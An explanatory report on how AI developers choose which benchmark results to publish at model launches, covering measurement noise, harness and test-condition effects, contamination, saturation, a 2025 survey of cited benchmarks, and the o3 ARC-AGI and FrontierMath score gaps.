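# Benchmark Selection in AI Model Launches and How to Read Cost-Performance Frontiers

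## What a launch announcement reports, and how choosing among results misleads

Most announcements of new AI models include results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can use to compare models. The developer typically reports a few scores in the announcement itself (the headline benchmarks) and a longer list in a launch table, next to the scores of rival models. Readers use the table to decide which company is ahead and, often, which model to pay for.

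The numbers are mostly true. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, an essay of July 2024 that is otherwise scathing about launches, grants that specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently, checked this for one science test. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score with its own measurement. No gap was larger than chance could explain. (Seven of the eight developers had reported the score themselves. Six of those seven scores lie above Epoch's, and the seven average about a point too high, so there may be a slight lean that the check is too coarse to catch.)

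A developer chooses which accurate results to publish, and that choice alone can make a model look clearly better than an equally good rival.

### How a score comes about

GPQA Diamond, the science test in Epoch's check, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing earns 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the benchmark's makers kept only questions that two experts answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out.

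To get a score, an evaluator puts each question in a prompt, sends it to the model, extracts the chosen letter from the reply and calculates the share of correct answers. Epoch AI found that four widely used programs for running GPQA Diamond used four different prompts. When it varied the prompt and settings for one model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, though with so few questions, chance alone could produce that spread. The blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks* treats a score as a function of the model, settings, harness and scoring.

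The harness is the software around the model during a test, including the prompts, the tools the model can call, and the rules for retrying. It matters most for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, and in that setting it is also called a scaffold. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests whether models can fix 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. According to Epoch AI, switching only the harness changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 on this benchmark by up to 11%, and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15%.

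A change of harness can even reverse the order of two models' scores. Snorkel AI publishes results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In the benchmark's own harness, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 73.9% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scores 66.1%. In their own developers' harnesses, Gemini drops to 65.8% and Claude rises to 68.9%, though this second gap is about as large as the error margins, so it is effectively a tie. A shared harness is better for comparing models, while a developer's own harness is closer to what its customers will use.

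Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model works before it answers, and so how many tokens (pieces of text) it uses. A model tested at its highest setting is slower and more expensive to use than the same model at a lower setting, so its score applies only to that slower, more expensive version.

The number of attempts can matter more than any of the factors discussed so far. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks in a single attempt. The same agent scores 52.9% if a task counts as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, and 15.5% if all five must succeed.

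The scoring rule comes last. For coding tasks, a program usually runs tests on the model's output, and both the tests and the surrounding setup can be faulty. When the Terminal-Bench (2026) team repaired 28 of its 89 tasks, one pairing of model and harness gained 12.1 points with no change to the model. Such repairs seem to change scores more than ranks. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, compared 19 agents before and after repairs and found nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.958). Ranks do change when success is defined differently. The usual rule checks only whether the final code passes. When *AgentLens* (2026) instead graded how eight models had reached their working solutions, some models moved by five places.

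### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

All this would do little harm if developers tested every model in a table the same way, but Google did not do so when it launched Gemini in December 2023. Pichai and Hassabis (2023) announced in *Introducing Gemini* that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, and was the first model to outperform human experts, whose score MMLU's creators estimated at 89.8%. On its product page, Google set Gemini Ultra's score beside 86.4% for GPT-4, with a footnote saying that the prompting techniques differed.

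The GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra scores came from very different methods. OpenAI reported the GPT-4 score, using the ordinary method of putting five solved examples in the prompt before the question. For Gemini Ultra, Google sampled 32 chains of thought (written-out lines of reasoning) per question. If enough of them agreed on an answer, Google counted that answer. Otherwise, it used the answer the model gave without reasoning. Google tuned the threshold for agreement for each model on a separate set of questions.

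To its credit, Google also ran GPT-4 with the 32 chains, and it printed the like-for-like figures in its technical report, *Gemini* (2023).

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| As announced (a different method for each) | 90.0% | 86.4% | Gemini by 3.6 |
| Five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| Immediate answer, no reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| 32 chains, no fallback | 85.0% | 87.3% | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
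| 32 chains with fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% | Gemini by 2.7 |

Gemini Ultra beats GPT-4 under only one of the four methods, a method Google had just invented. Reporting that result is defensible, because a technique that gets more out of a model is a real discovery, and Gemini Ultra kept its lead when GPT-4 was tested with the same technique. But the claim about human experts depends entirely on that technique, since Gemini Ultra scores no higher than 85.0% under any other method. A reader who saw 90.0 next to 86.4 would not have guessed that GPT-4 was ahead on the ordinary test.

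### How much of a lead is noise

Even under identical conditions, a score is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger pool that its makers could have drawn on. The standard error is then the typical distance between the score a model got and the score it would get on the whole pool. For a score s on n questions it is

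√(s(1 − s) / n)

A score of 85% on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198) ≈ 0.0254, or about 2.5 points. If two models each have an error of this size, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(2.54² + 2.54²) ≈ 3.6 points. A two-point lead, or about four questions, is therefore well short of the roughly 7 points needed for a statistically significant difference by the usual 95% criterion (1.96 standard errors).

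An evaluator who has both models' answers to every question can detect a smaller difference between them. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so part of the luck cancels when the evaluator compares them question by question. If their scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.5 points and the necessary lead falls to about 5. Launch tables don't include the question-level scores needed for this calculation, and they often lack error bars.

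Larger benchmarks are less noisy. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, which puts the standard error near 0.3 points, so the gaps of two or three points between Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 came from the evaluation method, not from sampling noise.

Agents' scores are also noisy because the same model in the same harness behaves differently from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's best and worst scores across ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. Scores still varied when the model was set to always pick its most likely next token. So a developer that happens to report a good run can show a gain of two or three points over its previous model without having improved anything.

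### Ten benchmarks out of thirty

Suppose two models are equally good, and the developer of one runs both on 30 benchmarks. The measured difference on each benchmark is pure noise, with a standard deviation of 3 points (slightly less than the 3.6 for GPQA Diamond above). Over all 30, the average difference is typically within about half a point of zero.

If the developer publishes only the 10 most favourable of the 30 results, the table will show a lead produced by selection. Among 30 draws from a normal distribution, the largest lies on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, the tenth largest lies 0.47 above it, and the top ten together average 1.06 above it. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the launch table shows an average lead of 3.2 points, from about 6 in the best row down to 1.4 in the tenth. All ten rows favour the new model in 98% of such launches, which is the probability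 of getting at least 10 heads in 30 coin tosses. Every number in the table is true, but the public never sees the other 20 benchmarks, on which the new model trails by an average of 1.6 points.

Readers who know some statistics can still be misled, because the usual standard error formula is valid only if the rows weren't chosen for their results. For the average of ten rows, it gives 3/√10 ≈ 0.95 points, so a lead of 3.2 points looks solid, at more than three standard errors from zero.

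Even a developer that drops only its 10 worst results and reports the other 20 still shows a lead of 1.6 points. With 100 benchmarks to choose from, the best 10 would show an average lead of about 5 points. Developers have many benchmarks to choose from. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counted 190 different ones in 61 evaluation reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025.

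Selection can mislead readers more or less in a real launch than in this toy case. Real models are better at some tasks than others, so their results differ across benchmarks by more than noise, and a selective developer has more favorable results to choose from (though the reader then at least learns what the model is good at). But developers can't easily leave out a benchmark that everybody expects to see. The size of the effect is also limited. If one model leads by 15 points in row after row, choosing among three-point random variations can't explain the lead.

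### Four kinds of choice

A developer can choose the benchmarks, the test conditions, the version of the model and the rivals shown. Launches from 2024 supply examples.

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it reported results on six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used to launch Claude 3 two months earlier. Chan wonders whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four, which readers couldn't tell from the announcement.

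OpenAI also chose which test conditions to report, as Google had done on a larger scale with Gemini Ultra. It listed GPT-4o's MMLU score with chain-of-thought reasoning, 88.7%, next to rivals' scores without it. Under the same conditions as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%.

Outsiders find it harder to see how a developer chose which version of a model to report. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a study which found that OpenAI, Meta and Google had privately tested many variants of their models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and released only the best scores. If ten variants are equally good, the highest score among them will, by chance, be on average 1.5 standard deviations above their true level. A developer may also test a different version from the one it sells.

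Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with the original GPT-4's scores from March 2023, although OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo. Chan found that GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had results. Chan doesn't accuse Anthropic of bad faith. OpenAI often updated its models without publishing new scores, and Anthropic did mention higher GPT-4 numbers in a footnote. Chan also thought, from using the models, that Claude 3 was slightly better, so the table's conclusion was probably right even though its GPT-4 scores were out of date.

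Some of these choices are easier for an outsider to detect than others. Anyone can spot a missing benchmark or an outdated rival model by comparing two launch tables. Unequal test conditions are described in the footnotes, if the developer wrote any. An outsider can't detect an unpublished variant from the announcement.

### Saturation and contamination

Developers also have good reasons to drop a benchmark. One is saturation, which happens when the best models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if scores are close to the ceiling and the gap between the best and fifth-best scores is within the statistical noise. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied met this definition. GPQA Diamond took about two years to saturate, and Epoch AI dates its saturation to the winter of 2025.

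The other reason is contamination, where test items have leaked into the training data, so a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes probing three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same.

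A little exposure to a benchmark's material can change a model's score. On HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, Google found that a hundred extra training steps on web text matching the practice questions, not the test questions, raised Gemini Ultra's score to 96.0%, above the 92.3% it measured for GPT-4. *Gemini* mentions this in the text, but its table lists the 87.8% scored without the extra training, far below GPT-4's reported 95.3%, so developers do sometimes publish comparisons they lose.

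Saturation and contamination make benchmark selection harder for outsiders to judge. A developer may drop a benchmark between two launches because it has become saturated or contaminated, or because the new model did badly on it.

### The missing column

Most launch tables also leave out what the scores cost. Gemini Ultra's 90.0% took 32 chains of reasoning per question, and a customer would have had to pay for all of them to get that accuracy. Current models also differ widely in how many tokens they use. In their leaderboard runs on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and its Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. A model with a low token price (what the developer charges per million tokens) can therefore still cost a lot per task.

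When models are compared on both score and cost, there is usually no single best one, because some models score higher but cost more. On a plot of score against cost, a Pareto frontier excludes any model that another beats on one measure without being worse on the other. A convex hull also excludes models that are beaten only by a mix of two others.

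## What eleven developers headlined in 2025

The launches of 2023 and 2024 show that developers can choose favourable results, but these few cases may not be typical. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded the benchmarks that eleven developers cited when releasing models in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks across 139 releases. Well over half of the benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements.

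The researchers conclude that developers use these benchmarks less to measure models than as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress. Their count is solid, but a count alone can't establish that conclusion.

### How the researchers counted

Baack and colleagues picked developers that did well on Chatbot Arena and had models in the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Seven are Western (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). For each release, the researchers read the press release or blog post and recorded every benchmark in it by hand. They merged variants of the same test unless the variants worked in fundamentally different ways. They found no benchmarks for 27 of the 139 releases.

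A plain count of mentions would favour whatever the busiest developers happen to like. The researchers therefore scored a benchmark's popularity as a geometric mean:

√(number of developers citing it × number of releases citing it)

If one developer cites a benchmark in 16 releases and no other developer does, the score is √(1 × 16) = 4. If nine developers cite it across 16 releases, the score is √(9 × 16) = 12.

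The data cover one year, so they can't show whether a developer dropped a test between 2024 and 2025. They also cover only announcements, and a benchmark missing from a blog post may well appear in the model card, the longer technical document that often accompanies a release. This matters for the finding that none of the 231 benchmarks tests safety, because developers usually put safety results in the model card. The figures about categories are less certain than the counts because a single author sorted the benchmarks by the ability they test, though the other two reviewed the sorting.

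The paper also contains two slips that don't affect its main counts. It treats SWE-bench Verified as a 2025 benchmark, but OpenAI published it in August 2024. Its discussion calls GPQA Diamond the most frequently cited benchmark, but its results put AIME 2025 first.

### Few tests in common

These were the ten most popular benchmarks of 2025, with their ranks among Western and Chinese developers.

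| Benchmark | What it tests | Overall | Western | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 6 | 2 | 30 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software issues | 7 | 5 | 5 |
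| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 10 | 14 | 8 |

AIME 2025, an American contest for high-school students, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. Use falls off steeply after that. The tenth most cited benchmark, a translation of MMLU called MMMLU, appeared in 24.5%, and the fifteenth, a mathematics contest called HMMT 2025, in 16.0%. (These percentages fit a base of 94 releases, not 139, probably because the researchers counted different sizes of one model as a single release.)

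If 44 of 94 announcements include AIME 2025, two picked at random will both include it about 22% of the time. For MMMLU, this falls to about 6%, and for HMMT 2025, to about 2%. So when a reader compares two announcements, even the most popular test will usually be missing from at least one of them. Launch tables fill some of the gaps, but the developer chooses the rival models and the test conditions.

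AIME 2025, the most widely shared test, has only 30 questions, so a score of 90% from a single run has a standard error of about 5.5 points.

Most benchmarks were used far less. Of the 231, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's releases, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release. Only about 55 appeared in releases from three or more developers.

Some of this fragmentation was unavoidable. The data include models that generate images, audio and video, and a speech-recognition test doesn't apply to an image generator. More than a quarter of the benchmarks also came out during 2025, and a second developer had only weeks to adopt one released in November. The 63.2% figure therefore overstates how often developers passed over a test they could have shared.

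### Changing labels and home-made tests

Developers also disagree about what a benchmark measures. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning. Alibaba has put it under instructions, "post-training" and "text". xAI first called it a coding test and later filed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

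This is partly harmless, since hard programming problems do take reasoning. But a reader who compares two companies' "reasoning" scores may be comparing a coding test with a science test.

Benchmark makers are the first to choose how their tests are labelled. Baack and colleagues examined five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. At least one of the five appeared in 74.5% of announcements, and all five lean towards science and engineering. GPQA Diamond contains only science questions, and mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam. A high score on either is good evidence of a model's ability in technical subjects, but much weaker evidence of its ability in law or history.

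In 36 cases (about 16% of the benchmarks), a developer tested its own model on a benchmark it had wholly or partly made. OpenAI made ten of these by itself. Roughly half of the 36 came out in 2025, so the practice seems to be growing.

A developer that writes its own test chooses which abilities to measure and knows in advance what its models are good at, which is a reason for suspicion. Some of these tests are still useful to everybody, and the developer has much less control over who wins once rivals run the test too. To make SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from an older academic benchmark, with three experts on each problem, and kept 500. Rivals adopted it, and it became the seventh most popular benchmark of 2025.

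### The errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Baack and colleagues argue that developers stay interested in a benchmark even after someone shows that it is faulty, which would suggest that benchmarks don't serve mainly as measuring instruments. Their main example is Humanity's Last Exam.

The exam has 2,500 public questions. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created it because leading models had passed 90% on MMLU (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). They accepted a question only if the leading models of the time failed it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and human experts then narrowed these down.

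This filter makes the exam hard, but it also selects for questions with wrong answers. When a contributor has supplied a wrong answer, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts came with a wrong answer. Nearly all of those 3,500 would pass and make up about 27% of the 13,000 questions that went to the experts, who would have to catch most of them.

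In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, reported that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The exam's makers ran their own check and put the figure at 18%.

More than 60% of the exam's mentions in 2025 announcements came after FutureHouse's report. Baack and colleagues take this as a sign that criticism has little effect. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the exam was only six months old in July and developers were still adopting it. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up 18% of the questions, so FutureHouse's finding concerned roughly 5% of the exam.

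*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later audit by researchers at Alibaba, one of the eleven developers, checked all 2,500 questions and found more extensive problems. It passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. The faults included missing assumptions and bad notation as well as wrong answers. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average with the corrected version. On questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points.

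Errors like these lower every model's score, so they undermine comparisons between models less than they undermine the claim that a score measures expert knowledge. Still, a correction of 7 to 10 points is larger than many of the leads developers advertise.

Moving to another benchmark wouldn't necessarily help. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. That figure is rough, because when the researchers tried the agent on three benchmarks with known faults, only about half of its findings closely matched the lists of those faults, although at least one list was incomplete. Even if the true share is half as large, developers who keep citing a faulty benchmark have few alternatives without major faults.

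### Why developers change tests

Developers have a reasonable defence against much of this. Old tests stop separating the best models, and new abilities need new tests.

*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) illustrates the first point. In August 2026, Agarwal and Jain surveyed published scores for four leading models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. None of the four had a reported score on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The Indian model Sarvam-105B had excellent reported scores on both, with 90.6 on MMLU and 98.6 on MATH-500.

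The same model is far behind on harder tests. It scores 78.7 on GPQA Diamond, against 94.1 for GPT-5.6, and 11.2 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, against 64.7 for Claude Opus 5. A launch table built around MMLU would show almost none of that difference, so leaving MMLU out makes the table more informative.

The point about new abilities also fits the 2025 data. Over the year, announcements cited fewer tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and more tests of agents. All twelve benchmarks that Baack and colleagues classed as "strategic planning" came out in 2025. Developers had begun to sell agents, and they could hardly have used an exam from 2020 to show what those agents did.

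OpenAI has explained one such change in unusual detail. It argued that SWE-bench Verified was contaminated and that many of its tests were unfair. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't reliably solve in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a model could fix the problem correctly and still fail.

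Those faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them fairly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In at least one of these, the model's written reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes. A higher score near the top of the scale could therefore reflect only better recall of the answers.

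OpenAI may have had other motives. The Decoder, a news site, pointed out that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially open models, so OpenAI might have welcomed its retirement. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which doesn't sell competing models, also switched to SWE-bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommended. But CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* mentions that developers were already switching, so its judgement wasn't fully independent.

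Wang and colleagues provide better support. Their auditing agent flagged both of the tasks that OpenAI had used as examples of unfair tests, without information from OpenAI's post. The faults in those two tasks were real, whatever OpenAI's motives were.

On the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew the recommendation it had made earlier that year. The withdrawal could again be read as self-interested, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best SWE-bench Pro score in Agarwal and Jain's survey. But the reversal was awkward for OpenAI, and the company published enough about its method for others to dispute it.

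Developers don't explain most missing scores. Agarwal and Jain list possible reasons: the developer never ran the test, ran it and kept the result private, left it out for strategic reasons, or had a model to which the test didn't apply. They found no scores from Anthropic for Claude Opus 5 on three coding benchmarks: DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Vibe Code Bench. GPT-5.6 had the best reported score on all three. Opus 5 may have done badly on them, but the missing scores alone don't prove that, and Opus 5 was ahead on SWE-bench Pro.

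### Are the benchmarks narrative devices?

Saturation explains why developers abandon old tests, but not why they so rarely settle on the same new ones, and certainly not why xAI moved a coding test under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Baack and colleagues are more convincing on these points. Developers seem to pick and label benchmarks partly to suit the story of each launch.

The data can't show whether developers also hide weaknesses, because Baack and colleagues recorded only which benchmarks developers published. Evidence of hiding would require a model's scores on the benchmarks its developer left out, and those scores would have to be worse than the ones in the announcement. The arithmetic of selection shows how large the effect could be, but not how often developers exploit it.

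The researchers have weaker support for their claims about what a score suggests to the public. GPQA's makers wanted questions for experiments on how people can supervise AI systems whose answers even experts struggle to check. Baack and colleagues infer that a high score therefore hints at a model too capable for human oversight, which feeds talk of superhuman AI. Some readers may take it that way, but the study includes no evidence about readers, and most probably see GPQA as a hard science test.

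### Are the published scores accurate?

A developer that chooses flattering tests may still report the results honestly. Epoch AI's comparison of published and independent scores on GPQA Diamond checks this directly for one benchmark. The results for the eight models it covers are below, in percent.

| Model | Developer | Published score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
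| Grok 4 | xAI | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

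(Mistral's "published" score comes from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed.)

The last column gives the z-score, which is the gap between the two scores divided by Epoch's standard error. For GPT-5, this is (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2 ≈ 0.55. No model's z-score exceeds 1 in absolute value, well short of the 1.96 needed for statistical significance.

This is good evidence against gross exaggeration but much weaker evidence against small exaggerations, because with standard errors this wide, a published score would have to be about 4 to 6 points too high to fail the test. The test is also more lenient than it needs to be. Epoch's standard errors are close to what the formula for 198 questions gives, so they seem to reflect mostly chance in which questions the benchmark contains. That source of error largely cancels when both scores come from the same questions.

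The agreement also doesn't prove that the scores reflect ability. If the questions had leaked into a model's training data, Epoch's score would be inflated just as much as the developer's.

All eight of these developers are among Baack and colleagues' eleven, so companies that have few benchmarks in common still report their GPQA Diamond scores accurately to within a few points. This makes sense because misreporting a score is riskier than withholding one. Anyone can run GPQA Diamond and catch a false score, but an outsider who suspects that a company has withheld a bad result usually can't prove it.

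The same reasoning limits how far Epoch's finding extends. GPQA Diamond was the second most popular benchmark of 2025, so a false score on it would be among the most likely to be caught. Outsiders have less reason to check a benchmark that only one company uses, and they can't check it at all if that company keeps the questions private. For widely used public tests, though, selection looks like a much bigger problem than falsification, so readers of a launch table can mostly trust the scores on those tests but have more reason to worry about which benchmarks were left out.

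## The o3 and Llama 4 launches, where the tested model was not the released one

An accurate benchmark score can mislead customers if it comes from a model they can't use. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 with record results on two hard benchmarks, but the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model that scored much lower on both. That month, Meta promoted its open model Llama 4 Maverick using the rating of a special chat version.

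### o3 on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people but were long difficult for AI models. The scores of OpenAI's GPT models had risen from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested an early version of o3 on 100 unpublished tasks and presented the results at OpenAI's launch event.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports o3's scores at two compute settings chosen by OpenAI. The model scored 75.7% with 6 samples (separate attempts) per task and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much compute.

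When OpenAI released o3 four months later, it confirmed that the released model was not the one ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize then tested the released model on the same kind of tasks and published the results in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

| Version of o3 | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
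| Released, April 2025 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |
| Released, April 2025 | Low reasoning effort | 41% |

With 100 tasks, the scores of 75.7% and 53% have standard errors of four to five points, so noise can't explain the gap between them. At medium effort, the released model returned answers to only 93 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if it had got all seven right, it would have scored 60%, so missing answers can't explain the gap either.

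At high effort, the released model answered 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard because the tasks that finished first tended to be easier. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give a score of about 30%. Publishing the 82% would have made the released model look almost as good as the preview.

To explain the difference, OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 used less computing per question and had been tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI also said it had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training tasks, which are separate from the test tasks, but hadn't trained the released model on them directly. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each change mattered, since ARC Prize had no version of the preview without the ARC training. Increasing the preview's samples from 6 to 1,024 added only 12 points, which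 is weak evidence that computing doesn't explain the whole drop, though the first few samples may matter much more than the last thousand.

The released o3 at medium effort was still the strongest public model ARC Prize had tested, but OpenAI's lead on this benchmark was much smaller than customers would have expected from the December announcement.

These scores are now far out of date. Epoch AI's 2026 page *Llama 4 Maverick* lists the best score by any model as 99% on ARC-AGI-1 and 96% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version on which the released o3 scored under 3%. Both benchmarks are saturated, and attention has moved to ARC-AGI-3.

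### The cost of 87.5%

ARC Prize has published three sets of cost estimates for the preview, and they differ by up to a factor of ten. OpenAI never sold the preview, so it had no token price, and ARC Prize had to assume one.

The first assumption can be worked out from a figure that the programmer and blogger Willison (2024) noted at the time: $6,677 for the 400 public tasks at the smaller setting. That run used 111 million tokens, so the price was about $60 per million. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, an expensive OpenAI model, which was ten times higher. In December 2025 it switched again, to o3-pro's $80 per million. On the 100 unpublished tasks, the preview used about 335,000 tokens per task at the smaller setting and 57 million at the larger one, which gives these costs:

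| Estimate | Assumed token price (per million) | Cost per task, 6 samples | Cost per task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

News reports used rounder numbers. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*, described the March revision as a rise from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per task. That headline is itself out of date, because the third estimate is much closer to the first. (ARC Prize's own table still has one row at the March price, for the public tasks with 6 samples. It makes them look six times as expensive as the unpublished ones.)

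Even at the latest price, the larger setting was a demonstration rather than a practical purchase. It cost about $453,000 more than the smaller one over the 100 tasks and solved about 12 more, which is roughly $38,000 per additional solution. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task. To its credit, ARC Prize published the number of samples and the compute ratio between the two settings from the start, and it required reported results to include efficiency.

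### o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI's other record was on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. According to Fortune (2025), models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2% of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that o3's announced score was 25.2%.

Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. In the same tests, OpenAI's smaller o3-mini and o4-mini did better than o3. OpenAI's 25% figure made the news, but Dataconomy points out that the company had also published a lower-bound score, which matched Epoch's 10%.

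Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had optimized the released model for speed and real-world use. Epoch AI hadn't taken part in OpenAI's test, so it could only list possible causes. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions a more powerful harness, more compute per problem, and a different set of problems (180 in OpenAI's test, 290 in Epoch's).

The choice of problems can't account for the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. If all 29 were among OpenAI's 180 problems, the released model's score on those would be only 16%. Epoch left ten problems out of its test because it had made them public, and solving all ten would raise that score to 22% at most.

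A difference in compute is a more plausible cause. Epoch limits the tokens a model can use on each problem, and in November 2025 it raised the limit tenfold, to a million, because models kept reaching it. The released o3 was tested before that change, so it had about 100,000 tokens per problem. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts a similar, earlier gap for o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's report and 11% in Epoch's test.

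Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had also commissioned and owned the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside. Epoch was still finalizing that set when it wrote the clarification, after OpenAI had announced its score.

Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the partnership. It asked before introducing FrontierMath in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 on December 20. The public learned about the funding that day, and about the ownership and access later. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known either. Epoch admits that it should have told them more, and that its contract allowed it to say an AI company was the sponsor.

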